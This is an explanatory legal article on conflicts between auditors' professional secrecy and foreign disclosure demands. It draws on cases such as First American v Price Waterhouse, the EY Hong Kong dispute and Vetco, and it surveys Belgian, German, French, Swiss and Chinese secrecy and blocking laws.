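# Professional secrecy and disclosure duties in cross-border third-party audits

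## How an audit comes under two countries' laws

In a third-party audit, someone independent of an organisation examines it against a standard, and others rely on the findings. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm (the auditor) checks the accounts of a company (the client) and gives an opinion on them that investors and lenders use. Other auditors examine factories, computer security or, more recently, the safety practices of AI developers. Auditors can only do this work if clients show them confidential information, so many countries forbid them to reveal it. The same countries want auditors to disclose what they know when a court is trying a fraud or a regulator is investigating one. Within a single country, the legislature can decide which duty takes priority. When one country requires secrecy and another orders disclosure, no legislature can settle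 the conflict for both, and the auditor may be unable to obey one law without breaking the other.

Foreign investigators want the auditor's working papers, which record the evidence it gathered, the tests it ran and the judgments it made. Disputes are hardly ever about access to the audit report, which for a listed company is public anyway. Luo (2015), in *Accessing Foreign Audit Work Papers and the Conflicting Non-U.S. Laws Defense*, gives the practical reasons for wanting the papers: they tend to be the best-organised guide to a complicated transaction, and they contain information that the company's own books lack. They are also the main means of checking the auditor. Only the papers show whether the auditor wrote to every large customer or took the finance director's word for the sales, because a report that approves the accounts looks the same either way.

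### Where a duty to disclose comes from

An auditor can be required to disclose information in three ways: through a lawsuit between other parties, a regulator's demand, or a standing duty to report.

Discovery is the stage before a civil trial in which the parties must give each other relevant documents. It is broadest in the United States. *Cross-Border E-Discovery* (New York City Bar Association, 2020) summarises the federal rule, under which a party may ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, so long as it is not privileged and the request is proportionate to the case. A subpoena, a court-backed order to a witness, can demand documents on the same terms from an auditor who is not a party to the case.

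In *First American Corporation v. Price Waterhouse LLP* (1998), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld an order requiring a British audit firm to produce documents for a lawsuit in which it was not being sued. The firm, Price Waterhouse, had been the worldwide auditor of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators closed in 1991 after an enormous fraud. First American, an American banking group that BCCI had allegedly bought in secret, was suing several people over the purchase and wanted the auditor's documents about it. The court remarked that the firm's position had given it unique access to documents that might be critical in unravelling the fraud.

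The British firm had wanted First American to begin with the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which a court asks another country's authorities to collect evidence for it. The US Supreme Court had already held in 1987, in a case against the French manufacturer Aérospatiale, that litigants need not always start there. The treaty did not help First American anyway, because Britain accepts such pre-trial requests only for documents that the requester describes individually, and an English court had already turned First American down.

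A regulator can demand information without filing a lawsuit. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) can send a notice to anyone it believes has information relevant to an investigation. If the recipient does not comply, the SFC (2014) explains, a court can look into the reasons and order compliance unless it finds a reasonable excuse. Tax authorities have similar powers. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Vetco Inc* (1981), the American tax authority had summonsed records, including Swiss ones, from a company and its accountants, Deloitte Haskins & Sells. Both objected that handing over the Swiss records would be a crime in Switzerland.

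An auditor under a standing duty to report must come forward unprompted, for instance when it finds signs of fraud. Bank supervisors also commission one-off reports from auditors, which give them information in much the same way. According to the trial court in *First American Corp. v. Price Waterhouse LLP* (S.D.N.Y. 1997), the Bank of England appointed Price Waterhouse's British firm in early 1991 to report on irregularities at BCCI, and regulators around the world moved to close BCCI that July partly because of what the firm reported. An auditor that reports abroad under a standing duty is arguably worse off at home than one that obeys a subpoena, because it has no specific order to show a prosecutor as proof that it had no choice.

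### Reaching the firm

A foreign authority can enforce any of this only if it has jurisdiction over the firm, and jurisdiction can depend on small facts. In the summer of 1997 Clive Newton, a partner in Price Waterhouse's British firm, was on secondment to the separate American firm in Manhattan. His job was human resources for management consultants and had nothing to do with BCCI. A process server handed him the subpoena in the office building. New York law lets a litigant serve a partnership by serving any one partner within the state, so the Second Circuit held that serving Newton was enough for jurisdiction over the whole British partnership.

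The trial judge in the S.D.N.Y. had issued the same order on different grounds. The judge found service on Newton insufficient and relied instead on the way the British firm had conducted the American part of its BCCI audit through the American firm, including specifying the form in which the American firm should report its findings. Those grounds have probably narrowed since. The New York City Bar Association points to two Supreme Court decisions, *Goodyear* (2011) and *Daimler* (2014), that limit the power of American courts over foreign companies with only slight ties to the place where the court sits.

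Regulators would rather rely on a statute than on where a partner is working. Luo explains that before 2002, American courts generally took the view that subpoenas from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, did not extend beyond the border. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires foreign firms that help to prepare audit reports for companies on American markets to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises such auditors and can demand their papers wherever they are. Under the Act's "deemed consent" provision, a foreign firm that issues an audit opinion, or does material work on which a registered firm relies, counts as having agreed to produce its papers and to answer to American courts. The meaning of "material" is open to some argument, so an affiliate that checks only a tiny subsidiary might not be covered. The SEC brought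 no enforcement actions under the provision between 2002 and 2010.

### Who controls the papers

Jurisdiction over a firm does not settle which papers the firm must hand over. American rules cover documents in a person's "possession, custody, or control" but do not define the phrase. Possession is usually obvious, so disputes are about control. Some courts ask whether the firm has a legal right to obtain the document on demand. Others ask only whether it could get the document in practice, even without a legal right. *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2024), from the Sedona Conference, a legal think tank, lists eight federal circuits where courts have used the legal-right test and six where courts have used the practical-ability test. Three circuits are on both lists.

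The think tank wants courts to drop the practical-ability test, partly because it can oblige a company to get documents from a foreign affiliate that may not lawfully release them. Rodriguez, a federal judge, criticizes both tests in the 2026 article *Who Has "Possession, Custody, or Control" of the Employee's Personal Mobile Device*, arguing that the legal-right test encourages evasion and that the practical-ability test offers no good solution when the person holding the document refuses to hand it over. The article is about employees' phones, but both criticisms apply fairly well to accounting firms.

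The large accounting networks are legally made up of separate national firms that share a global brand but, as Luo describes them, neither own nor manage one another. When the SEC asked the American firm for papers held abroad, that firm could answer that it had no control over them, and the foreign firm that held them was arguably out of reach. Private litigants met the same answer. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), buyers who suspected a price-fixing cartel sought papers from the American firm Coopers & Lybrand that its Swiss namesake held. The court applied the legal-right test and refused to order production, reasoning, in a passage that Rodriguez quotes, that such an order will often be futile because the firm has no certain way of getting the documents.

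First American argued that Price Waterhouse was one worldwide partnership, so that an order against one firm would reach the others. It had decent evidence, since the firm had told BCCI that it was the bank's "sole auditor" and a British partner had signed accounts as "Price Waterhouse" without naming a country. The S.D.N.Y. judge accepted that BCCI might have relied on this, but New York law requires direct reliance by the party making the claim, and First American had not relied on it directly. The order therefore bound only the British firm, and the Cayman, Luxembourg and Emirates firms did not have to hand over their papers.

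A Hong Kong court took a harder line in 2014. Ernst & Young (EY) in Hong Kong had been the auditor of Standard Water, a mainland Chinese company that applied for a Hong Kong listing. EY resigned over inconsistencies in the company's documents, and Standard Water withdrew its application days later. A separate mainland firm, EY Hua Ming, had done the fieldwork. When the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) asked for the audit papers, EY first replied that Hua Ming had them and then that the law prevented it from handing them over, according to the SFC's (2012) account when it went to court. The South China Morning Post reported testimony that the Hong Kong firm, which had signed the audit report, had "little" contractual control over work that brought in only HK$873.

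The argument failed because, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong Court orders Ernst and Young to hand over auditing records* (2014) relates, the Chinese-law experts on both sides agreed that Hua Ming had acted as something like EY's agent, and an agent must give its principal the records of the job. EY was therefore entitled to the mainland papers. The SFC's *Ernst & Young produces audit working papers in Hong Kong* (2014) records that EY had also found some of the documents on hard drives in its own Hong Kong office. EY handed those over and appealed about the rest. It dropped the appeal a year later, and the SFC's *EY's appeal over audit working papers discontinued* (2015) reports that it had produced everything by then.

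Under a legal-right test, much depends on what the firms in a network have agreed about access to papers. A network could write its contracts to keep papers in their home country, which is the kind of evasion that worries Rodriguez.

### Four conditions for a true conflict

An auditor that has lost the argument about control can still plead that foreign law forbids disclosure. Sometimes this is right, and sometimes the foreign law is merely inconvenient. A true conflict is a situation in which no lawful course satisfies both countries' laws, and it needs four things at once:

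1. The auditor holds the material, or has the right to obtain it.
2. A foreign authority can compel the auditor to disclose it.
3. A law that binds the auditor forbids the disclosure. This may be a rule of professional secrecy or a blocking statute, which forbids giving information to foreign authorities except through an approved channel.
4. No lawful route is open, whether by consent, by an exception in the law or through an official channel.

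Price Waterhouse and EY each satisfied the foreign court that they held the material and were compelled to produce it, but failed on the questions of whether another country's law prohibited disclosure and whether there was a lawful way to disclose. EY relied on China's state secrets law. According to Clifford Chance, the experts agreed that China had no blanket ban on sending audit papers to Hong Kong and that the restrictions depended on what the papers contained. Neither expert had seen the papers. EY had not asked the mainland authorities for permission, arguing that the SFC should do so. The SFC had asked the mainland securities regulator for help but received none because Hua Ming disputed the regulator's authority over it.

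Price Waterhouse listed five obstacles in English and Cayman law, including bank secrecy, court injunctions and a Cayman confidentiality statute with criminal penalties. The judge in the Southern District of New York noted that English courts had already varied the injunctions on request and that the firm had not yet sought some of the consents it said it needed. "The attempt must be made before the barrier can be termed insuperable," the judge wrote. If anyone had then refused, the firm could have returned to court and cited the refusal as its justification.

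In *Vetco*, the Ninth Circuit considered a Swiss law that forbade giving business secrets to foreign bodies, unless only private interests were at stake and the owner of the secret consented. The court required the accountants and their client, who relied on the ban, to prove that it applied. It also declined to make the tax authority wait for the owners' consent, which would have taken time and money and might have reduced what the authority received. Consent can therefore allow an auditor to disclose if the auditor obtains it in time, but the foreign authority need not wait for it.

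In a hypothetical case, a pump manufacturer in country A sells bonds to investors in country B and is audited by a firm in A. B's regulator suspects that a third of the company's reported sales never happened. It orders the firm to send its working papers within sixty days, under a statute that covers every auditor whose report appears in a prospectus in B. A's criminal code forbids auditors to give client information to foreign authorities. The client refuses to consent, no exception in the code applies, and the two countries have no arrangement for sharing working papers. The firm would therefore commit a crime in A by sending the papers and break B's law by withholding them.

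Now change one fact at a time and leave the rest alone.

If a firm in country C tested the sales, kept the papers, and has no obligation to share them, the auditor in A can truthfully say it has nothing to send, although a court that applies the practical-ability test might press it to try to get them. B's regulator will have to turn to the firm in C, where the same conflict may arise under C's law.

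If B's statute instead covers only auditors on B's register, and this auditor never registered, the regulator's letter is only a request. The auditor can decline it and follow A's code without breaking either country's law.

If A's criminal code does not mention auditors and only a clause in the auditor's contract with the client requires silence, the auditor is under contractual confidentiality, a duty the parties created by agreement and the client can waive. This is the least clear-cut of the changes, since a judge in A could still award damages for a breach. But the auditor is weighing a private promise against B's statute, because A itself has not forbidden disclosure.

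Finally, there is no conflict if the auditor has a lawful way to disclose before the sixty days run out. The client might sign a consent that A's code recognises, the code might contain an exception for suspected fraud, or A's own regulator might agree to collect the papers and pass them on. If A's regulator is still considering the matter on day sixty-one, the conflict returns, so whether one exists can depend on how quickly the regulator decides.

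The example leaves out penalties because they affect what the auditor will do, not whether a conflict exists. The auditor will probably hand over the papers if A's code carries a small fine and B can shut the firm out of its market, and withhold them if A threatens prison and B can do little more than reprimand. Actual penalties vary widely. The New York court set a sanction of $1,000 a day for Price Waterhouse's British firm, and suspended it during the appeal. Under Chinese criminal law, Luo notes, an accountant who passes state secrets to a foreign organisation could go to prison for life.

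Judges consider the risk of punishment. In *Vetco* the Ninth Circuit treated it as a question of hardship and observed that nobody had cited a prosecution for obeying an American court in such a case. That is a fair reason to have less sympathy for the auditor, but a prohibition still applies even if prosecutors don't enforce it. In the same case, however, a representative of the Swiss Federal Attorney suggested that someone acting under an American court order might be able to plead duress. If Swiss judges accepted that defence, Swiss law would contain its own exception, and the accountants could comply with both countries' laws.

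## The auditor's duty of secrecy

An auditor that refuses to hand over papers abroad may be relying on its contract with the client, its profession's code of ethics or criminal law, and often all three apply. A Belgian auditor who leaked a client's file to a newspaper would break its contract, face disciplinary proceedings and risk prosecution. But the three protect different people and make different exceptions for court orders and suspected crimes, so an auditor can have a strong excuse for refusing under one and none under another.

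### Contracts

An audit normally starts with an engagement letter, in which the auditor promises to keep the client's information confidential. The promise protects only the client, who can waive it. Others whose information appears in the audit papers, such as a supplier that gave the client a secret discount, are not parties to the letter and would usually need another ground to sue.

A promise of confidentiality rarely defeats a court order. Baker McKenzie's *Global Privilege and Professional Secrecy Guide* (2025), a law firm's survey of 38 jurisdictions, explains that in Australia a litigant cannot withhold a document merely because it is confidential or commercially sensitive. Once the document is handed over, the other side may use it only for that lawsuit, and the parties can agree to restrict who sees it.

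Contracts also bind certification bodies to confidentiality. These firms check whether, for example, a factory's quality controls or a company's information security meet a published standard. The international standard that governs them, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), requires them to manage client information "through legally enforceable agreements" and to get the client's written consent before passing any of it to a third party. Information about a client from other sources, such as a complainant or a regulator, is confidential too. If the law requires a certification body to release confidential information, the body must tell the client what it released, unless the law forbids that.

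A certification body that receives a foreign court order can usually comply with both the order and the standard it follows by producing the documents and informing the client. However, the standard does not specify which country's law applies, so a client in another country could argue that it agreed only to disclosures required by its own country's law. This would be a dispute over the meaning of the contract, and at worst the certification body would pay damages.

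### Professional codes

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that professional bodies in many countries adopt. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) bases its own rules on this code. ICAEW (2026) lists confidentiality as one of five fundamental principles, along with integrity, objectivity, competence and professional behaviour. Paragraph R114.1, which ICAEW's *Disclosure of confidential information for members in practice* reproduces, requires accountants "to respect the confidentiality of information" they receive through professional work.

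The duty of secrecy has wide exceptions. Under ICAEW's *Defaults or unlawful acts*, guidance for members who come across wrongdoing, an accountant needs the informed consent of whoever is owed the duty before disclosing information, "unless there is a legal or professional duty or right to disclose". The international code's examples include a legal duty to produce documents for a lawsuit and a professional right to answer a regulator's inquiry or defend one's own interests in legal proceedings. Consent permits disclosure only if no law prohibits it.

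The code has a separate section on suspected crime, known as NOCLAR (for "non-compliance with laws and regulations"), which took effect in 2017. An auditor who suspects an offence must first raise it with the client's management and board. If they do not respond properly, the auditor considers whether to go to an authority, even where no law requires a report. The auditor can go straight to the authority when expecting an imminent breach that would cause substantial harm to investors, creditors, employees or the public. IESBA's first draft, in 2012, would have obliged auditors to report some suspected illegal acts. After the profession objected, IESBA replaced this duty with a right to report, which does not apply where local law forbids disclosure.

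The code permits accountants to make disclosures that a statute requires, but not those that a statute prohibits. A professional body can fine or expel a member who breaches confidentiality, which seriously threatens the member's livelihood, but an auditor can hardly rely on the code to refuse a foreign court's binding order. To justify refusing, the auditor needs a law that prohibits the disclosure.

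### The Belgian criminal rule

Belgium imposes a strict duty of secrecy on auditors. For more than a century and a half, the rule was Article 458 of the Criminal Code, which is set out in *De omvang van het beroepsgeheim van de bedrijfsrevisor* (2024), a brochure from IBR, the Belgian institute of registered auditors. Article 458 covers doctors, pharmacists, midwives and "all other persons" who hold secrets entrusted to them because of their status or profession. They commit a crime if they reveal such a secret, except when testifying in court or before a parliamentary inquiry, or when the law requires or permits the disclosure. Article 86 of a 2016 statute applies the rule to auditors, audit firms, trainees and the people they are responsible for.

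The penalty for breaching professional secrecy used to be one to three years in prison, a fine of €100 to €1,000, or both. A new Criminal Code came into force on 1 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *'The solution is not in prison'*. The Chambre des représentants' *Projet de loi relatif à la mise en concordance de dispositions légales* (2026), a government bill that updates cross-references in other statutes, shows that the old offence is now in Article 352. The new code sets a "level 2" penalty for it, according to the text in the papers of the Chambre, the lower house of Belgium's parliament. For a person, level 2 means six months to three years in prison or one of several alternatives, including electronic monitoring and 120 to 300 hours of community work, according to another Chambre document. For a firm, it means a fine of more than €20,000 and up to €360,000, or an alternative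 such as probation.

The maximum prison term has not changed, but a judge now has more ways to avoid imposing one. Damien Vandermeersch, the magistrate who led the drafting, told The Brussels Times that courts should avoid prison whenever they can. An auditor who argues abroad that disclosure would lead to prison therefore has a slightly weaker case than before.

According to the IBR, the duty of secrecy covers whatever the auditor saw, discovered or overheard in the course of its work, even without the client's knowledge, and it never expires. It covers the working papers, the correspondence and the letter to management about weak controls. An auditor can break it by naming a client whose appointment is not public, or by inadvertently revealing that a company is in trouble. A copy of an invoice becomes secret once the auditor has written notes on it or put it in the electronic audit file.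 The duty does not cover material that the law requires the company or the auditor to publish. The IBR represents the profession and has some interest in a broad reading. In US litigation, a Belgian law professor acting for investors argued for a narrower reading that would protect only what the client had entrusted to the auditor.

The offence requires a deliberate disclosure, but not a wish to do harm. An auditor who carelessly leaves a briefcase on a train may owe damages but has not committed the crime. Belgium's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2022), describes the offence as voluntarily revealing a professional secret while knowing or having reason to know that the law prohibits it. An auditor who sends papers to a foreign regulator after taking legal advice fits that description fairly well, and a good motive would not help unless one of the exceptions applied.

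#### Exceptions

An auditor that a court calls as a witness may speak without committing an offence, but it may also stay silent. According to the IBR, an auditor that decides to speak must tell everything it knows.

An auditor that is a defendant in a criminal case or a claim for damages may also defend itself with whatever material it thinks useful, even if the client asks it not to. It cannot invoke secrecy merely to escape the case, and a judge may treat allegations it leaves unanswered as proved. Defence in a foreign lawsuit raises the question of how much of the file the auditor needs. A few papers might be enough to show that it checked the sales, while the plaintiffs want the whole file.

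An auditor that suspects money laundering must immediately notify Belgium's financial intelligence unit, must not tell the client, and must answer the unit's follow-up questions. Since 2021 it must also tell the Treasury if the official register of a company's owners does not match what it knows. But no provision lets it answer the Treasury's further questions about that report, so it has to refuse them. Belgian auditors have to read exceptions to secrecy literally, so a statute that permits a disclosure does not by itself permit them to answer questions about it.

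The old Article 458 also lifted secrecy where a *wet*, a *decreet* or an *ordonnantie* (Belgian enactments of the federal parliament, the regions and communities, and Brussels, respectively) required or permitted disclosure. An American subpoena is none of these, so on a plain reading it does not lift secrecy, although an American judge has read the exception to include an American court order. The new Article 352 refers only to "the law", which removes this textual argument for the auditor, though the drafters probably only meant to shorten the wording.

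### Can the client consent?

In Belgium, a client's permission may not be enough to release an auditor from secrecy. The IBR treats the auditor's duty of secrecy as a matter of public order, meaning that it exists for society's benefit and private parties cannot set it aside by agreement. Colette-Basecqz (2019) reports in *Le secret professionnel* that most Belgian writers draw the same conclusion about professional secrecy in general, while a minority think the person who confided the secret can release the professional from it.

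The dispute over whether a client can release its auditor from secrecy is about whom the duty protects. If it exists for the client, it makes little sense to prosecute an auditor for a disclosure the client requested. If it exists so that everyone can trust auditors, a single client cannot waive it. This second, public-order view also has a practical argument, since a company under investigation has little real freedom to refuse consent. Refusing looks like guilt, so regulators would routinely demand consent if it were always effective. However, refusing to recognize consent can also block a disclosure that the company wants.

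Article 86 allows an auditor to issue a certificate or a confirmation with the client's written consent. The IBR interprets both terms as covering only cases where the recipient already has the information and wants assurance that it is correct. A bank that holds a company's sales figures can therefore ask the auditor to confirm them, but it cannot obtain the audit file. The IBR also takes the view that a client cannot release the auditor from secrecy where the information also concerns third parties, and the working papers of any large audit contain information about customers, suppliers and employees. The client can still hand over its own documents, such as original invoices, but these do not show an investigator how the auditor assessed them.

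Section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes a *Wirtschaftsprüfer* (licensed auditor) who reveals another person's secret "without authorisation". A client's consent counts as authorisation. The penalty is a fine or up to one year in prison, rising to two years if the auditor acts for payment or to harm someone. Prosecution normally requires a complaint from the injured party, which a client that has consented is unlikely to make.

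In Germany, the difficulty is deciding who can release the auditor from secrecy on the client's behalf. Wirecard, a payments company that EY had audited, collapsed in 2020 after almost two billion euros turned out not to exist. When a parliamentary committee called the auditors as witnesses, they declined to testify without a release from Wirecard's former executives. The Federal Court of Justice held in January 2021 that the insolvency administrator, who by then ran the company, could give the release alone. An executive suspected of fraud therefore cannot keep the auditor silent after losing control of the company. In Belgium, where secrecy is a matter of public order, the administrator's release might have had much less effect.

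### A French auditor's duty to report crime

French law punishes auditors for revealing secret information, but it punishes them more heavily for failing to report a client's criminal offence. Article 226-13 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who reveals secret information that they hold through their status, their profession, or "a function or a temporary assignment" with up to one year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The Commercial Code separately binds statutory auditors to secrecy about "facts, acts and information" that they learn through their duties. However, an auditor who discovers a criminal offence at a client must reveal it to the public prosecutor and cannot be held liable for doing so. Failure to reveal it carries up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

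This is a duty towards one recipient. French law tends to lift auditors' secrecy only for the people or bodies it names. The 2020 version of *Article L822-15*, published on Légifrance, releases a parent company's auditors and those of its subsidiaries from secrecy towards each other. It also releases auditors from secrecy towards the commission that checks campaign accounts and the judge who hears election disputes. Disclosure to a foreign securities regulator would need its own provision. Without one, an auditor who had told a French prosecutor everything would still commit an offence by sending the same file to New York.

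German auditors have no comparable general duty to inform prosecutors. They report irregularities in their audit report, which goes to the company's supervisory board. Under a 2014 EU regulation, if the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer suspects irregularities and the client does not investigate, the auditor must also inform the authority that its country has designated. A report made in good faith does not breach any secrecy rule.

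Belgium also releases the auditors of a group of companies from secrecy towards each other, and the IBR quotes a provision that extends this to anyone doing similar work under another country's law. Papers can therefore lawfully leave Belgium for a group audit. Once an American parent company's auditor has them, an American court can order that firm to produce them, and the Belgian firm may never learn of the order.

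### Privilege and other neighbouring rules

Professional secrecy is distinct from legal privilege, though lawyers in these disputes sometimes treat them as the same thing. Privilege is a right to withhold communications with a lawyer from a court or an opponent. Baker McKenzie explains that in Australia it belongs to the client, who can waive it, and that it generally does not cover advice from accountants. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that federal law recognizes no confidential accountant-client privilege. It reasoned that an independent auditor performs a "public watchdog" function and owes its ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors. An American judge may therefore see an auditor's secrecy as a foreign peculiarity, though a similar claim by a lawyer would look familiar.

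France's Conseil constitutionnel upheld a law that makes legal opinions by companies' in-house lawyers confidential, subject to two reservations about how to interpret it (*Décision n°2026-900 DC du 18 février 2026*, 2026). According to AFJE's *Confidentialité des consultations des juristes d'entreprise*, a summary by the in-house lawyers' association, an opinion must carry a prescribed label to be protected, and a company cannot invoke the protection in criminal or tax matters. This protection depends on the document and the kind of proceeding, whereas an auditor's secrecy depends mostly on who holds the information, and an auditor who breaches it risks imprisonment.

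A trade secret is valuable information, such as a formula or customer list, that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who takes or reveals it unlawfully, but under the EU's 2016 directive a disclosure is lawful if the law requires or allows it. An auditor's file may contain many trade secrets, but it will also contain facts with no commercial value, such as the name of the employee who signed a delivery note, and professional secrecy covers those too.

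Countries treat bank secrecy differently. In English law it is an implied term of a bank's contract with its customer. *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924) allows disclosure under legal compulsion, in the public interest, in the bank's own interest or with the customer's consent. In Switzerland breaching bank secrecy is a crime, and the Banking Act's offence extends to the staff of a bank's audit firm. An auditor of a Swiss bank can therefore have two criminal duties of secrecy about the same account, bank secrecy and the auditor's own professional secrecy, and an exception to one does not automatically apply to the other.

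Regulators also have secrecy duties once they receive the audit papers. These duties affect the client more than the auditor, because they determine whether an audit supervisor can pass a file on to prosecutors or plaintiffs. The IBR cites Belgian case law under which a professional body may not tell the public prosecutor about signs of crime it learns of in disciplinary proceedings. This secrecy partly explains why auditors can speak freely to their institute.

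### Does secrecy follow the person or the task?

Audit firms do much work unrelated to accounts, such as testing the security of a client's computer systems. If a foreign authority demands the test results, whether criminal secrecy law protects them depends on the country and, to an uncomfortable degree, on which company signed the contract.

In Belgium, an auditor's duty of secrecy probably covers security testing. The IBR states that the duty extends to everything an auditor does, as long as the information has a necessary connection with the profession. The duty also binds employees, subcontractors and any company that belongs to an auditor but does not itself practise auditing. A specialist security company that ran the same test would not be on the list in Article 86. It could still fall under Article 352, which applies generally to people who hold secrets by profession, but a court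 would first have to accept that security testing is such a profession.

In German law, the Commercial Code's duty of secrecy applies to whoever audits the annual accounts, so it would not cover a security test. Section 203 of the Criminal Code instead applies to the person, provided that the secret reached the auditor in its capacity as a *Wirtschaftsprüfer* (licensed public auditor). The statute that regulates the profession lists expert work and business advice among the profession's activities, so a security test by a licensed firm plausibly qualifies. The argument is much harder to make if the firm's sister consulting company does the test without a licence and without assisting a licensed auditor.

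The French rule covers what auditors learn through their duties. This wording seems to tie secrecy to the task, but other assignments can also belong to the profession, because the Commercial Code has expressly allowed statutory auditors to provide services and certificates outside the statutory audit since 2019. The general offence in Article 226-13 is wider. It refers to a temporary assignment, so it might even apply to a tester who is not an accountant, though it is doubtful that a purely private contract is enough.

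### Rihan v Ernst & Young

One English case involved a non-financial audit of this kind. Amjad Rihan, a partner at EY in Dubai, led a review of whether Kaloti, a large gold refiner, followed the local commodity authority's rules on responsible sourcing. His team found that Kaloti had made billions of dollars of cash transactions and had accepted gold bars from Morocco coated with silver to get around export restrictions. Rihan wanted the findings reported properly, but EY's management did not support him, and the published reports left out the worst findings. Fearing for his safety, Rihan left Dubai. He then left EY and took the story to the press in 2014.

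Rihan sued EY companies in London, and the High Court ruled for him in April 2020. Mr Justice Kerr held that the companies had owed him a duty to take reasonable steps to protect him from financial loss if they did not handle the audit ethically, and had breached it by helping to keep the findings from the public. The judge assessed their conduct against the international code for accountants, although the audit was not of accounts. The damages, mostly for lost earnings, came to about $10.8 million plus £117,950.

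The judgment was a victory for Rihan, but it settles less for other whistleblowing auditors because it concerned the duty EY owed to its own partner. Kaloti was not suing for breach of confidence, and no foreign court or regulator was demanding the file. The case does not establish that auditors may publish a client's secrets whenever their firm behaves badly, and it does not address situations where criminal law forbids publication. It was also a first-instance decision on a new kind of duty, so other judges are free to disagree.

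A firm that suppresses findings and cites client confidentiality may have to compensate the partner whose career it ruins. Local secrecy law still determines what that partner may lawfully reveal. In Belgium, a 2022 whistleblower statute gives auditors a defence if they report a breach of EU or national law under the statute's conditions. An auditor who went to the newspapers without meeting those conditions could still face prosecution.

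## Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids giving information to foreign authorities or proceedings except through an approved channel. It protects the state, whereas professional secrecy protects clients or public trust in auditors. Suppose the pump manufacturer in country A is innocent and wants its auditor to send everything to the regulator in country B. The company's consent has no effect under a blocking statute, because the company cannot waive the state's interest.

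A Belgian client cannot release its auditor from professional secrecy, but it can still hand over its own documents. A blocking statute typically binds the client too, along with its employees and its bank, but only when the information is being sent abroad. A treaty or a government office usually determines what information can be sent.

Many of the older laws responded to American litigation. In the 1970s the American company Westinghouse sued uranium producers around the world over an alleged cartel, and Canada, Australia and Britain then adopted rules that let ministers stop companies from handing evidence to foreign courts. Lawyers also use "blocking statute" for laws against obeying foreign sanctions, such as the EU's 1996 regulation on American sanctions. Those laws mainly concern trade, though a 2026 Chinese decree covers both trade and evidence.

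### France

Law 68-678 of 1968 began as a way to keep French shipping companies' documents from American maritime regulators. Parliament widened it in 1980, and it now contains two prohibitions. The first, in Article 1, bars French nationals and residents, and the managers and staff of companies with an establishment in France, from giving foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information if the disclosure could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order.

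Article 1 bis matters more to auditors. It forbids anyone to request, seek or communicate the same kinds of information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, even if disclosure would do no harm. It covers even the price of a client's office chairs if someone wants that information for a lawsuit in New York. Because the request itself is forbidden, an investigator who asks questions in France can commit the offence even if nobody answers. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a firm.

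Treaties take precedence over both articles. In civil cases, foreign parties usually obtain evidence through the Hague Evidence Convention, under which a French judge or an approved commissioner collects it. A company that receives a foreign request must also report it to the government. For decades, few companies reported these requests, and those that did received little help.

Under a decree that took effect in April 2022, these reports go to SISSE, an office for economic security in the economy ministry. Within a month of receiving a complete file, SISSE gives an opinion on whether the law applies to the request, but it does not grant permission. The company can show the opinion to the foreign court or regulator. If SISSE says the law applies, the auditor still has to find a treaty route.

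The reform followed a 2019 report by Raphaël Gauvain, a member of parliament, who also wanted to raise the penalties substantially, to two years in prison and a €2 million fine for individuals and a €10 million fine for companies. The government changed the procedure by decree but did not raise the penalties, because only parliament could do so.

The best-known conviction, from 2007, is called Christopher X because French judgments hide the names of the people involved. California's insurance commissioner was suing French companies over the takeover of Executive Life, a failed Californian insurer. Christopher X, a French lawyer working with the commissioner's American lawyers, gave a former director of one of those companies a false account of how its board had made its decisions, hoping that he would correct it. France's Cour de cassation upheld a fine of €10,000. The case shows that prosecutors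 can use Article 1 bis, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to an auditor who produced papers under a court order, because Christopher X was under no compulsion and had used deceit.

### Switzerland

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone in Switzerland from performing, for a foreign state and without permission, an act that belongs to the public authorities. Taking evidence is a court's job there, even in a civil case, so an American lawyer who questions a witness in Zurich for a trial in Chicago may be committing a crime. A federal department can authorise such acts, but the Federal Council (the Swiss government) decides politically important cases. The maximum penalty is normally three years in prison.

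A party to a foreign lawsuit can generally send its own documents to the court hearing the case. In 2021, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager's chairman who had given American clients' files to the US Department of Justice, even though he had taken legal advice beforehand. The court held that a party may hand over material it is free to dispose of, but that non-public information identifying third parties must go through official assistance between states. An auditor's position looks worse than the chairman's, because working papers consist largely of information about other people and the auditor is often not a party to the case.

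The accountants in *Vetco* cited Article 273, which bans passing on business secrets. It is a blocking statute only in part, because the owner's consent lifts the ban unless the Swiss state has its own interest in the secret.

In 1973 Stanley Adams, then an executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission documents about the firm's dealings with its vitamin customers. The Commission used them in a competition case against the company. Swiss police arrested Adams at the end of 1974, and in 1976 a court gave him a one-year suspended sentence for the disclosure. He could not argue that a foreign order had compelled him, because he had volunteered the documents, but he had given them to a public regulator investigating a real breach of competition law.

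### China's standing prohibitions

Article 177 of China's Securities Law, in force in its present form since March 2020, prohibits foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China. It also prohibits organisations and individuals from sending documents about securities business out of China without the consent of the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the other departments concerned. The article itself sets no penalty. It was one of the laws at issue in the long dispute over American inspections of Chinese audit firms.

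Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. It covers all data, not only data related to securities, but it applies only to disclosures to those bodies. A firm that breaches it can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the firm can lose its licence. The managers responsible are also fined.

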